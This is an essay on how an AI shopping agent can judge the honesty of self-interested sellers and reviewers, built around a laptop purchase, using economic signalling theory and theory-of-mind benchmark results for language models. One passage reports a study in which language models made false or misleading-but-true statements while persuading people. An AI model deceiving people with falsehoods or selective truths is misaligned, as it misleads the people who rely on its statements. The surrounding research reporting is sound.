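The commission the selfish reviewer would earn on a sale makes his praise less informative and his warning more informative. He writes "skip it" 12% of the time when the laptop is good and 17% of the time when it is bad, so this warning should lower the agent's belief that the laptop is good from 50% to about 42%. His praise raised that belief by only about one point. The same warning from an equally selfish reviewer with no commission would lower it only to 45%.

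For the same reason, an agent can generally believe a seller who says that the hinge is cracked. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) gives the example of a tobacco executive who acknowledges the health risks of smoking. He would give such a statement extra weight only if the speaker really made it, it really harmed the speaker's interests, and the reader knows enough about the situation to judge that harm.

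Sellers know that admissions make them look honest. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to mention a weakness before presenting the strengths of a case. Admitting to a "small scratch on the lid" might cost the seller $5 and make his battery figure much more convincing. The agent should believe him about the scratch but hardly change its estimate of the battery, because a selfish seller might mention the scratch too. Admitting to a cracked hinge that takes $100 off the price is better evidence of honesty, because a selfish seller would have good reason to hide it.

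### Ten reviews from one source

Oktar and colleagues model one author at a time, but an agent often reads many reviews together. In the table, a benevolent reviewer without a commission recommends a good laptop 86% of the time and a bad one 14% of the time, so his recommendation multiplies the odds that the laptop is good by about six. If ten such reviewers decide independently and all write "buy it", the odds become about 66 million to one. If one person wrote all ten reviews under different names, the odds are still about six to one, because he made only one decision.

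The agent usually doesn't know which of these has happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller bought every review on the page, and that bought reviews are always favourable. Otherwise, the reviewers are benevolent, unpaid and independent. One favourable review then raises the agent's belief that the product is good to 79%, and three raise it to 87%. But ten favourable reviews and no unfavourable ones raise it to only 75%, less than a single review did.

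Belief that the laptop is good falls because honest reviewers make mistakes. Even if the laptop is good, ten honest reviewers will all recommend it only about 22% of the time, whereas a seller who buys ten reviews can make sure they are all favourable. After ten favourable reviews, the chance that the seller bought them has risen from 10% to 51%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but any reader who takes seriously the possibility that the reviews were bought should eventually stop being reassured by more praise.

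An agent should therefore check whether reviews have a common cause before counting them as separate evidence. They might have appeared on the same day, share odd phrases or link to the same sales programme. If ten real people each received a free laptop from the manufacturer, their reviews would contain more information than one person's, because each used a different machine, but all ten might be too generous for the same reason.

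### Where the benevolence weight comes from

The experiments do not show how to find λ. Participants rated the advisers themselves, so the close fit suggests that they combined their ratings sensibly, but does not show that the ratings were right. A person may know from years of experience how much a friend cares about her, while an agent that has just found a listing knows almost nothing about the seller.

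The agent can still use the model without knowing λ exactly. Suppose it thinks the paid reviewer is equally likely to have λ = 0.9 or λ = 0.1. On average he recommends a good laptop 88% of the time and a bad one 50%, so "buy it" raises the agent's belief that the laptop is good to 64%.

The agent can also learn about λ from how a recommendation turns out. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues model children as learners who work out how helpful a speaker is while learning about the world from him. If the agent finds that the laptop was bad, the probability that this reviewer is the benevolent kind should fall from 50% to 17%. If the laptop was good, the probability should not change, because both kinds of reviewer recommend good laptops equally often when paid to. An agent that trusts paid reviewers more after every good tip will therefore end up trusting them too much.

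Incentives are usually easier to find than λ. A marketplace may publish its fees, and a reviewer may disclose that he earns money from links. Loi argues that an agent estimating what someone is likely to say should use documented commitments and track records, and avoid stereotypes. An agent that guessed a seller's honesty from his name or grammar would treat many sellers unfairly and would probably predict badly.

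The best response to uncertainty about λ is to try several values and see whether the decision changes. After the paid reviewer says "buy it", the agent's belief is 56% if λ = 0.3 and 74% if λ = 0.7. If the agent needs to be 80% sure before it spends the user's $500, neither is enough, so it can ask for a battery report instead of trying to estimate the reviewer's character.

### When the author expects a suspicious reader

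The author in the model naively expects a literal reader. A real seller may know that buyers discount his praise and write with that in mind.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found that people disagree about how a persuasive speaker will behave. In their game, a contestant sees five sticks and shows one to a judge to convince him that the sticks are long on average. A rival contestant tries to convince him that they are short. Of 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first, and only this group treated a stick that barely counted as long as a reason to think the others were short. The other 238 expected weaker evidence first. Barnett and colleagues suggest some of them may have thought a contestant would avoid his strongest evidence to seem neutral.

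Conradie and colleagues compare this kind of author to a conjurer who lets the audience think they have spotted how he cheats, so that they miss the real trick. People may be poorly defended against this tactic. *Under the Influence* cites a 2026 study which found that listeners are not vigilant about speakers who exploit listeners' inferences.

A seller who expects an agent to be vigilant will probably try to change what the agent believes about the author. In the example, "buy it" raises belief to 51% when a selfish reviewer on commission says it, and to 86% when a benevolent reviewer with no commission does. The seller therefore has a good reason to pose as an ordinary owner.

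One response is to have the agent reason one step further and model an author who expects readers to be vigilant. Conradie and colleagues arrange authors and readers in levels like this. But an agent can't easily tell how many steps ahead a particular seller is thinking, and it could overestimate or underestimate the number. It seems safer to rely more on evidence the seller can't easily shape, such as a repair shop's inspection, and to treat a review as neutral only if there is some reason besides its tone to think so.

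Vigilance is still useful. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) simulated speakers who never lied but chose which truths to tell. Readers who allowed for possible bias took longer to recover the truth than credulous readers but did so more accurately, even when the speakers aimed only to persuade. An author who also lies about who he is poses a harder problem.

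### Is this an *ad hominem* argument?

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a view because of who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry describes the circumstantial version of the *ad hominem* fallacy as alleging that a position rests on self-interest and not on good evidence. Its example is a study by factory owners showing that their pollution is within the legal limit. The owners benefit from this conclusion, but the study may still be sound.

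The best reply is that the model is for judging how far to trust an author's word, and a good argument does not depend on anyone's word. When the seller writes "the battery is at 90%", the agent has only his word, so his reliability is part of the evidence. When he writes "three other sites charge more for this model", the agent can check the three sites, and after that his motives no longer matter. Loi makes the same distinction between testimony, where the source is relevant, and claims that a reader can verify directly. Under the model, self-interest is also never proof that a claim is false.

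Some philosophers go further and defend ad hominem arguments. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock discusses a letter to a newspaper that attacked the actress Brigitte Bardot's record on compassion after she called for an end to Canada's seal hunt. Hitchcock considers it relevant to question her standing, because media reports attributed no arguments to her and her fame was the main reason her appeal got attention. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, also holds that ad hominem arguments are often legitimate, and that ordinary standards of evidence are enough to explain why.

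A reader may let suspicion of the author affect its view of the argument. Loi tested five chat systems and found that they could rate the same text very differently depending on who it was attributed to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same national-security argument an average strength of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. Loi wants such systems to judge separately whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible and whether the source really wrote it.

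Telling an agent to ignore the author may not be enough to keep these judgements apart. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. It might be more reliable for the agent to assess the seller's price comparison with his name removed, and to consider his motives only when judging the battery figure, which it has to take on trust.

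## What interested authors leave unsaid, and which signals still inform

The λ model does not cover a seller who expects a suspicious reader. For such cases, economists look for an *equilibrium*, in which authors write whatever serves them best given how readers will interpret it, and readers interpret it correctly given how authors behave. Real people often fall short of this, but an equilibrium shows which statements could still inform a reader after sellers have adapted to suspicion.

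### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call claims that anyone can freely make and the reader cannot check, such as "barely used", *cheap talk*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a well-informed sender's interests differ from the receiver's, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In the standard example, the laptop's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent wants its estimate to be exactly right. The seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high but no higher, perhaps because a badly disappointed buyer would return the machine. Each side loses the square of the distance between the agent's estimate and the one that side prefers.

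Exact figures cannot stay informative here. If the agent believed them, a seller whose laptop has quality 0.5 would report 0.6. The agent would learn to subtract 0.1, the seller would start adding 0.2, and eventually the agent could infer nothing about quality from the figures.

A vague statement can stay informative because lying would exaggerate more than the speaker wants. If the seller can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3" on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that believes him will estimate the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A seller whose laptop is worth 0.2 would like the agent to think 0.3. If he tells the truth, the estimate is 0.15 lower than he wants, but if he lies, it is 0.35 higher, so he tells the truth.

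The cutoff of 0.3 follows from the seller's bias. Call the cutoff c and the bias b. The agent estimates c/2 after the lower message and (1 + c)/2 after the higher one. A seller whose laptop is exactly at the cutoff must find the two messages equally good, or sellers just to one side of it would switch. He wants an estimate of c + b, so this must lie halfway between the agent's two estimates:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

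With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, the cutoff is 0, so there is no lower range and all sellers make the same claim. A seller with a bias of 0.1 also can't split the scale into three ranges. By the same reasoning, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here, so three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2, and the scale's length is 1.

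The two-range result is only the best case. According to Columbia University lecture notes on the model, an equilibrium exists for every number of ranges from one up to the maximum. With one range, the agent ignores what the seller says, so the seller has no reason to make it informative.

A one-time laptop seller usually wants as much money as possible whatever the laptop's quality, so his bias is far above 0.25 and his praise conveys almost no information. His word alone is still useful when he and the user want nearly the same thing. He has little reason to lie about which evening he is free or which keyboard layout the laptop has, since a wrong answer would waste his time too.

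### What a missing battery report means

The seller can also offer evidence the agent can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end are the models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which an author can withhold information but cannot lie. In between, lying is possible but carries a penalty. Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, propose that even false messages inform a listener who knows the speaker's aim, provided that bigger lies carry bigger penalties. If the buyer will check the battery at pickup, a seller takes a bigger risk by claiming 100% than by claiming 90%, so even inflated claims will tend to be higher for better batteries.

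When authors can withhold information but can't lie, their silence can reveal what they're withholding, through a process economists call *unravelling*. Suppose sellers can either post a genuine battery report or leave it out, and battery health is equally likely to be 100, 80, 60 or 40%. The agent will pay more for a battery it thinks is better. If nobody posted a report, the agent would assume the average, 70%, so sellers with 100% or 80% would do better by posting theirs. Once they do, a missing report must come from a seller with 60% or 40%. The agent's estimate then falls to 50%, and the seller with 60% posts a report too. That leaves only the seller with 40%, so the agent can infer 40% from a missing report.

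Unravelling depends on the agent knowing that the seller has a report. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, the reader can't tell whether a silent author is hiding something or has nothing to show. If half of all sellers have no report, whatever the state of their batteries, the agent should estimate that silent sellers' batteries average about 63%. A seller with a 60% battery then prefers to stay silent and pass as someone without a report. If only one seller in five has no report, the estimate falls to 55%, and the seller with a 60% battery does better by posting the report.

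An agent can make a seller's silence more informative by asking for the missing information. Most laptops can produce a battery report in about a minute, so the agent can ask a laptop seller for one and include instructions. If the seller still sends nothing, it is less likely that he just didn't have a report.

Disclosure may also cost money. If a shop charges $25 to certify the battery, and each percentage point adds $2 to the price, a seller with a 60% battery would gain only $20 by proving it to an agent that assumes 50%, so he keeps quiet even though he has nothing to hide. The agent is right to assume 50%, because the silent sellers have either 60% or 40%.

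#### Readers who overlook silence

Unravelling also fails if readers don't infer that withheld information is unfavourable. In the simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much the senders withheld.

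Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the mistake in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. They had 414 students play a game with a red urn and a yellow urn, each equally likely to be used. The urns held balls lettered A to D, with 45% As and 10% Ds in the red urn and 10% As and 45% Ds in the yellow. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one or more of those balls but could not fake any. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accuracy, while senders earned more the higher the receiver's answer, whatever the urn's colour.

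When the sender had a single ball, he showed it only 66% of the time, although theory predicts at least 78%. Receivers who saw nothing gave answers about 10 percentage points too high, compared with 5 points when they saw the ball. In a version with three balls, receivers who saw nothing overestimated by about 15 points. These receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had, so they could not attribute his silence to a lack of evidence. An article on VoxEU, an economic policy research site, recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence".

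### True statements that mislead

A seller with plenty of evidence rarely needs to stay silent, because he can choose the best of it. In the urn game, when only one ball is drawn and it is an A, the receiver's belief in a red urn should rise from 50% to 82%, and receivers answered 82% on average. If the sender always picks his best ball from 50, an A should raise that belief only to about 50.1%, because even a yellow urn almost always supplies one, but receivers answered 64%. Farina and colleagues found that people made errors of similar size with hidden and selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common.

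Mediocre evidence can count against a claim when it is the best an author had to choose from. A single B, drawn alone, should raise belief in a red urn to 56%. If the B is the best of ten balls, belief should fall below 1%, because ten draws from a red urn would almost certainly include an A. In Barnett and colleagues' stick contest, participants who expected to see the strongest stick averaged 35 after seeing a barely favourable one, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Similarly, if a seller had several recent photographs to choose from and the best shows a scratched, dusty lid, the agent may learn more about the item's condition than the seller intends.

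Not every sender cherry-picked. Farina and colleagues identified a minority who showed their best balls when the urn was red but refused to when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders in the version where senders could show three balls out of 50. They earned about 51 points a round, while the most selective group earned about 65. Because of them, what senders showed was more informative than theory predicted. An agent that assumed every seller was as selective as possible would therefore be too suspicious of some honest ones.

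#### Asking for more, or for something specific

When senders had ten balls, letting them show three instead of one made their messages much more informative. The correlation between the urn's true colour and an ideal reader's guess rose from 0.43 to 0.82. With 50 balls, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, because a sender with so many could usually find three good ones. Similarly, a marketplace rule requiring at least three photographs would probably do little, because anyone with a phone can take 50.

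The agent can instead ask to see something specific, such as the left hinge with the lid half open. Farina and colleagues also discuss this remedy, using the example of a recruiter who specifies which parts of a candidate's work history to report. They warn that it can backfire, because limiting what a sender can choose to show also removes the information his choice would have given. That seems a small loss for a laptop buyer who already knows which part is likely to break.

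#### Literal truth and what the reader concludes

In ordinary language, an author can also choose the words. *JANUS* (2026), a test of whether language models mislead people with true facts, draws on research into *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Fang and colleagues give the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The vigilant readers they simulated were harder to mislead because they considered what else the speaker could have said. Such a reader would infer that the researcher would have said "most" if most patients had improved.

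Listeners lacked this vigilance in *Selective truths* (2026), the follow-up by Fang, Guan and colleagues that *Under the Influence* cites. The simulated readers of 2025 could protect themselves because their designers had built them to ask about alternatives. Whether a reader would think to ask without being warned is a separate question.

Selecting facts seems to persuade people about as well as lying does. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a randomised experiment, reported in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. Even so, persuaders made false statements in about half of the conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where people and language models tried to persuade others which answer to choose. Models made misleading but true statements in 37% of their conversations, and people did so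 in 25% of theirs. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading truths without any falsehoods.

Misleading truths were associated with about 1.5 times the odds of success in that study, though skilled persuaders may have used them more. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. A marketplace seller has more reason than a persuader in an experiment to keep to true statements, since a buyer can return a laptop that doesn't match its description.

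A long list of true statements can also mislead. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a forum essay on selective reporting, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After 10,000 flips, someone could list about 100 tails as evidence that it favours tails. Similarly, a refurbisher with 10,000 customers could fill a page with 100 genuine testimonials even if 99% of buyers were unhappy.

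Literal truth is not always the best test of honesty. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic model of lying, notes that a true message can mislead readers who expect exaggeration, and that those readers can still understand an untrue message if they correct for the exaggeration. If most sellers on a site describe a good laptop as "excellent", readers will assume that a laptop a scrupulous seller calls "good" is worse than it is. The agent should interpret a seller's words by how other sellers on that site use them, rather than by their dictionary meanings.

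### Choosing the test instead of the results

An author who reports every result honestly can still influence a reader by choosing what to test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, the sender commits to a test before knowing the result, and the reader knows how the test works and sees the result.

Suppose 30% of a refurbisher's laptops are good, and the agent buys a laptop only if it is at least 50% sure the laptop is good. The agent never buys without a test, and with a perfect test it buys only the good 30%. The refurbisher can sell more by using a lenient test that passes every good laptop and three in seven bad ones. Out of 100 laptops, 30 good and 30 bad ones pass, so the agent is exactly 50% sure that a laptop that passed is good, and the refurbisher sells 60.

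Even when the certificate is honest and the agent interprets it correctly, the agent gains nothing on average if a bad laptop costs the user as much as a good one is worth. A stricter buying rule would help if the refurbisher knew about it before choosing the test. If agents insisted on being 80% sure, he could pass only 7.5 bad laptops for every 30 good ones. He would then sell 37.5 out of 100, which is still more than the 30 he would sell with a perfect test, so he would have reason to accept the stricter standard. An agent can learn little from a "certified" badge unless it knows what proportion of bad laptops would earn one.

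### Promises that would cost a dishonest seller more

A selfish author's statement can still inform a reader who can't check it, if making the statement costs a dishonest author more than an honest one. This idea, called *costly signalling*, goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants. A banner advertisement for a laptop, however expensive, costs the same whether or not the laptop works, so the agent can't tell which is true from the advertisement alone.

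A warranty costs the seller more if the laptop is bad. Suppose the seller promises to pay $200 if the laptop fails within three months, and 5% of good laptops and 40% of bad ones fail in that time. The promise then costs the seller an average of $10 for a good laptop and $80 for a bad one. If the warranty adds $40 to the price, only the owner of a good laptop profits by offering it. Grossman's 1981 paper covered both warranties and disclosure, which both work by letting sellers of good products do something that would be unprofitable for sellers of bad ones.

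A stranger's three-month warranty is no more informative than his other claims if he can close his account to avoid paying. *Escrow* solves part of this problem, because the marketplace holds the user's money until the laptop arrives and matches its description. An honest seller waits a few extra days for his money, while a dishonest one may lose the sale and the postage. A refundable deposit works similarly. If the seller leaves $100 with the marketplace and gets it back only when the buyer confirms the laptop's condition, he has a reason to describe the hinge accurately. Neither helps with a fault that appears after the marketplace releases the money, and a warranty is more useful in that case.

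These arrangements are also informative when a seller avoids them. The laptop's seller wants a bank transfer, which would bypass escrow. He may only want to avoid the marketplace's fee. The agent can test this by offering to cover the fee if he accepts payment through the site. With a $20 fee, the laptop would cost the user $500 instead of $480, and a seller who cared only about the fee would have no reason to refuse. If he refuses, the agent should trust his description of the laptop much less.

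Reputation can discourage a seller who expects to keep trading from hiding defects, just as a deposit can. A dealer who makes $20 on each laptop and expects 200 more sales would lose $400 if a complaint drove away a tenth of his customers, so he would be foolish to hide a cracked hinge for an extra $150. This gives no reassurance about someone clearing out a cupboard, who may never sell another laptop, or about a dealer about to close his account.

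*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) applies costly signalling to online speech and examines how the internet changes the reputational reasons for telling the truth. Anonymous authors are hard to hold to account, but online statements also reach more people and last longer. On a marketplace, this suggests that the agent should consider how much the seller would lose if he lost his account. Whatever the seller writes about himself, a five-year-old profile with 400 completed sales is hard to replace, while a new one takes minutes to create.

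### When polished text costs almost nothing

Good writing used to be a useful signal because it took effort. Capable or interested applicants were more likely to spend time on a careful, specific cover letter. Language models have removed most of that effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of an online labour market, found that language models had disrupted signals that used to be informative. In its model of a market where writing takes no effort, written applications stop working as a signal at all.

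Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The tool made letters match job posts more closely, but after it was introduced, the correlation between this match and employer callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' previous jobs on the site, which a writing tool can't supply.

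Other readers adjust less. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. It also describes earlier evidence that people judged an apology less sincere when they knew AI had helped write it. Most readers never learn whether AI helped write a particular message, and no tool can reliably tell them. The freelance employers perhaps adjusted faster because they read many applications and could see how their hires performed.

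A shopping agent should therefore give almost no weight to fluency, politeness, length or a reply that addresses the user's exact needs, because a dishonest seller can now produce all of these without effort. Their meaning may even have reversed, since a clumsy message no longer suggests a careless seller when he may simply have typed it himself. Warranties, escrow and deposits remain informative because their cost depends on what happens to the laptop, not on how hard the offer was to write. A sales record falls in between, because it helps only if the sales and feedback are real, and AI makes fake reviews easier to write.

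A costly signal also works only if the reader can tell it from a description of one. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested how much information ten language models would disclose when told in text that their environment was secure, and again when a technical check confirmed it. Seven disclosed more after the check, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure. But GPT-5.2 responded almost as much to the bare claim, and three models disclosed less after the check succeeded. Newer models may do better. An agent that responds like GPT-5.2 would treat "buyer protection included" in a seller's message much like actual escrow, so it should confirm any such protection on the marketplace's own payment page.

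### Two questions for any listing

The agent can begin by asking what the author would have said if the claim were false. A seller who had carried the laptop to work every day for two years could still write "barely used", so the phrase should hardly change the agent's estimate. He would be much less likely to write "full refund through the site if the battery is below 85%", because he would expect to have to pay it.

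The agent should also consider what an honest author would have shown. It should judge this from comparable listings rather than an ideal one, because many honest sellers post a few poor photographs and never think to mention the battery. If nearly all comparable listings include a battery report, its absence is a bad sign. If hardly any do, the agent learns very little from its absence and should ask about the battery.

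For the $500 laptop, the agent could request the battery report and a photograph of the open hinge beside a slip of paper with today's date. Both would take an honest seller a few minutes. A report showing 82% would contradict his claim of 90% but give the agent a figure for setting a price. If he answers a question about the pickup time within minutes but ignores both requests, the agent should drop the 90% figure. Using the earlier assumption that one seller in five cannot produce a report, it should value the laptop as if its battery were at about 55%.

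## What theory-of-mind tests show about language models

When a seller answers a question about pickup but ignores one about the battery, the buyer's agent has to guess what the seller knows and what he hopes the buyer will assume. Psychologists call the ability to make such guesses *theory of mind*. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of test questions for language models, defines it as attributing mental states, such as beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, to oneself and others. The term comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff about chimpanzees.

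The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. A child who doesn't yet understand that Sally can be wrong will say the box, since that is where the marble is. Most children begin to pass at about four. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was. In a harder, second-order version, the child has to work out what one character thinks another character believes.

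Most theory-of-mind tests for language models deal with what people know or believe, and far fewer deal with what they want. An agent needs some idea of both to interpret a message like a laptop seller's "I can do $480 if you pay today." The seller might want quick cash or just more space. What he knows about the laptop matters, and so does what he believes about the buyer. If he assumes the buyer hasn't seen the price history, he may expect a bluff about a deadline to work.

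### The early dispute

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. For the version of his paper published in 2024, he wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Each consisted of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed copies of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The GPT-3.5 models of late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as well as six-year-olds had done in earlier studies.

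The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski's first version within weeks. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she thought the bag contained chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam had filled the bag herself. Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average, because anyone who understood why Sam was wrong in the original story would also see why she was right in the altered ones. Kosinski's published version partly answered this objection by including true-belief stories, which a model that always trusted the label would fail.

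James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people, or better, at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on *faux pas* stories, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a key fact, such as insulting curtains without knowing that their host has just bought them. This was mostly due to caution, as GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not establish whether the speaker knew. It did much better when the researchers asked which was more likely. Llama 2 beat people on these stories, apparently because it treated speakers as ignorant whatever the story said. Because caution can lower a score and bias can raise it, a score alone doesn't show how well a model infers what someone knows.

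### Newer models on old and altered stories

Current models have largely mastered the original tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several of them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. All four answered the Sally-Anne questions correctly, and only Grok lost marks on the second-order version. GPT-5 also got full marks on a set of stories involving white lies, sarcasm and double bluff. In 2023, most models scored below children aged seven to ten on tests of this kind.

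The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that the stories could not have been in the models' training data. Claude scored 71% of the available marks when it reasoned before answering and 50% when it didn't. GPT-5 scored 68%. No model fully solved the stories with a see-through container, and all scored zero when the object was on top of a container instead of inside it.

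In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. Adu would presumably see the flower there as soon as he came home, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to picture the room. Claude's wording makes it seem more likely that it recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached its conclusion. The paper gives no human scores for the new stories, and some people would probably also say the chest.

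A habit of expecting false beliefs may also explain an odd pattern in results that de Haan and colleagues collected from another team. On reworded Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o did better on true beliefs, with 81% correct, than on false ones, with 39%. In the laptop case, a model like o1-preview might assume the seller never noticed a crack that is visible in his own photograph.

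The same collection includes a test about a person moving around a house, in which the model has to infer what the person believes and what they are trying to do. O1-preview answered 96% of the belief questions correctly but only 51% of the goal questions. DeepSeek R1 scored 74% and 25%. A single test can't establish that goals are always harder to infer than beliefs, but a shopping agent needs to know what a seller wants at least as much as what the seller believes.

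Models also score lower on stories selected for difficulty. *ExploreToM* (2024) is a program that generates false-belief stories and keeps those that models often get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some types of these stories. But training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents. At least some of the difficulty therefore comes from a lack of such training.

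### Knowing that someone is unaware, and using it

Language models are much worse at predicting and judging what people do than at stating what they know. This matters because an agent has to predict what a seller will do and judge what he has done, but seldom has to state what he knows. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, predict whether she will pay or report it, and, after learning that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden flaws. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

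| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's 15% is far below chance, so it must usually have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, even though it had correctly answered that she didn't. It made a similar mistake about a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after thinking step by step, GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep his distance and call animal control.

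The models did much better when reminded of their own first answer. Given the reminder "Mary is not aware", Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour correctly 97% of the time, up from 67%, and the accuracy of its judgements rose from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o's accuracy on judgements rose only to 42%. A general instruction to think step by step helped less, but when Gu and colleagues combined the reminder with more specific reasoning instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97% across the questions. It could make the inference but often failed to without help.

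Perhaps the models interpreted "reasonable" differently, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three models, and accuracy never exceeded 30%, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. The results are weaker evidence about the newest systems, because OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, the latest model in the study.

This error could make an agent unfair to an honest seller. Suppose the agent has read that the manufacturer is recalling the laptop's battery, and the seller writes, "Never had a problem with it." If the agent judges him as if he had read the recall notice too, it will take him for a liar and may turn down a good laptop. It would do better to send him the notice and see how he responds.

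### When a stated belief is false

Models can also confuse belief with fact when the speaker states the belief outright. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues gave 24 models about 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, according to Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). In one task, a person states a belief and then asks the model whether they hold it. If a user says, "I believe this laptop has a ten-hour battery. Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, even if the battery lasts four hours.

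When asked about a user's stated beliefs, GPT-4o answered 98.2% of questions correctly if the belief was true, but only 64.4% if it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models often checked whether the belief was true instead of answering the question. Newer models averaged 95% on questions about a third person's false beliefs, compared with about 63% for the user's own.

This is fairly encouraging for agents reading what sellers write, since sellers are third parties. But sellers write in the first person, as in "I believe it's the original battery", and the study doesn't show how a model treats such a sentence on a web page.

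The low scores may partly reflect an attempt to be helpful, since a user with a false belief often needs to hear that it is false. A follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), therefore tried 18 verbs for believing, along with instructions that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The results depended on the phrasing. An agent should keep the seller's belief separate from the facts however he words his message, because an honest seller can be wrong about whether the battery is original.

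### Conversations and negotiations

In a conversation, the agent also has to remember who heard what. *FANToM* (2023) tests this with conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say. Because a model could get single questions right by luck, it earns credit only if it correctly answers every question in a set about the same conversation. In the results that de Haan and colleagues collected, Llama 3.3 did this 0% of the time, GPT-4o 11%, DeepSeek R1 38% and o1-preview 44%.

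A model that scores zero here may still have understood something, but the strict scoring suits an agent's work. If the marketplace's support staff join an email thread halfway through, they may not know that the seller has already promised a refund. An agent that remembers this in one reply and forgets it in the next could easily lose the user's refund.

*NegotiationToM* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) tests a situation closer to buying a laptop. It uses conversations in which two people negotiate how to divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The model has to infer what each person most wants, what each believes the other wants, and what they intend by each remark. The models tested, including GPT-4, did significantly worse than people, even when they reasoned step by step. The models only read the conversations and never had to make an offer themselves.

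### Tests in which the model has to act

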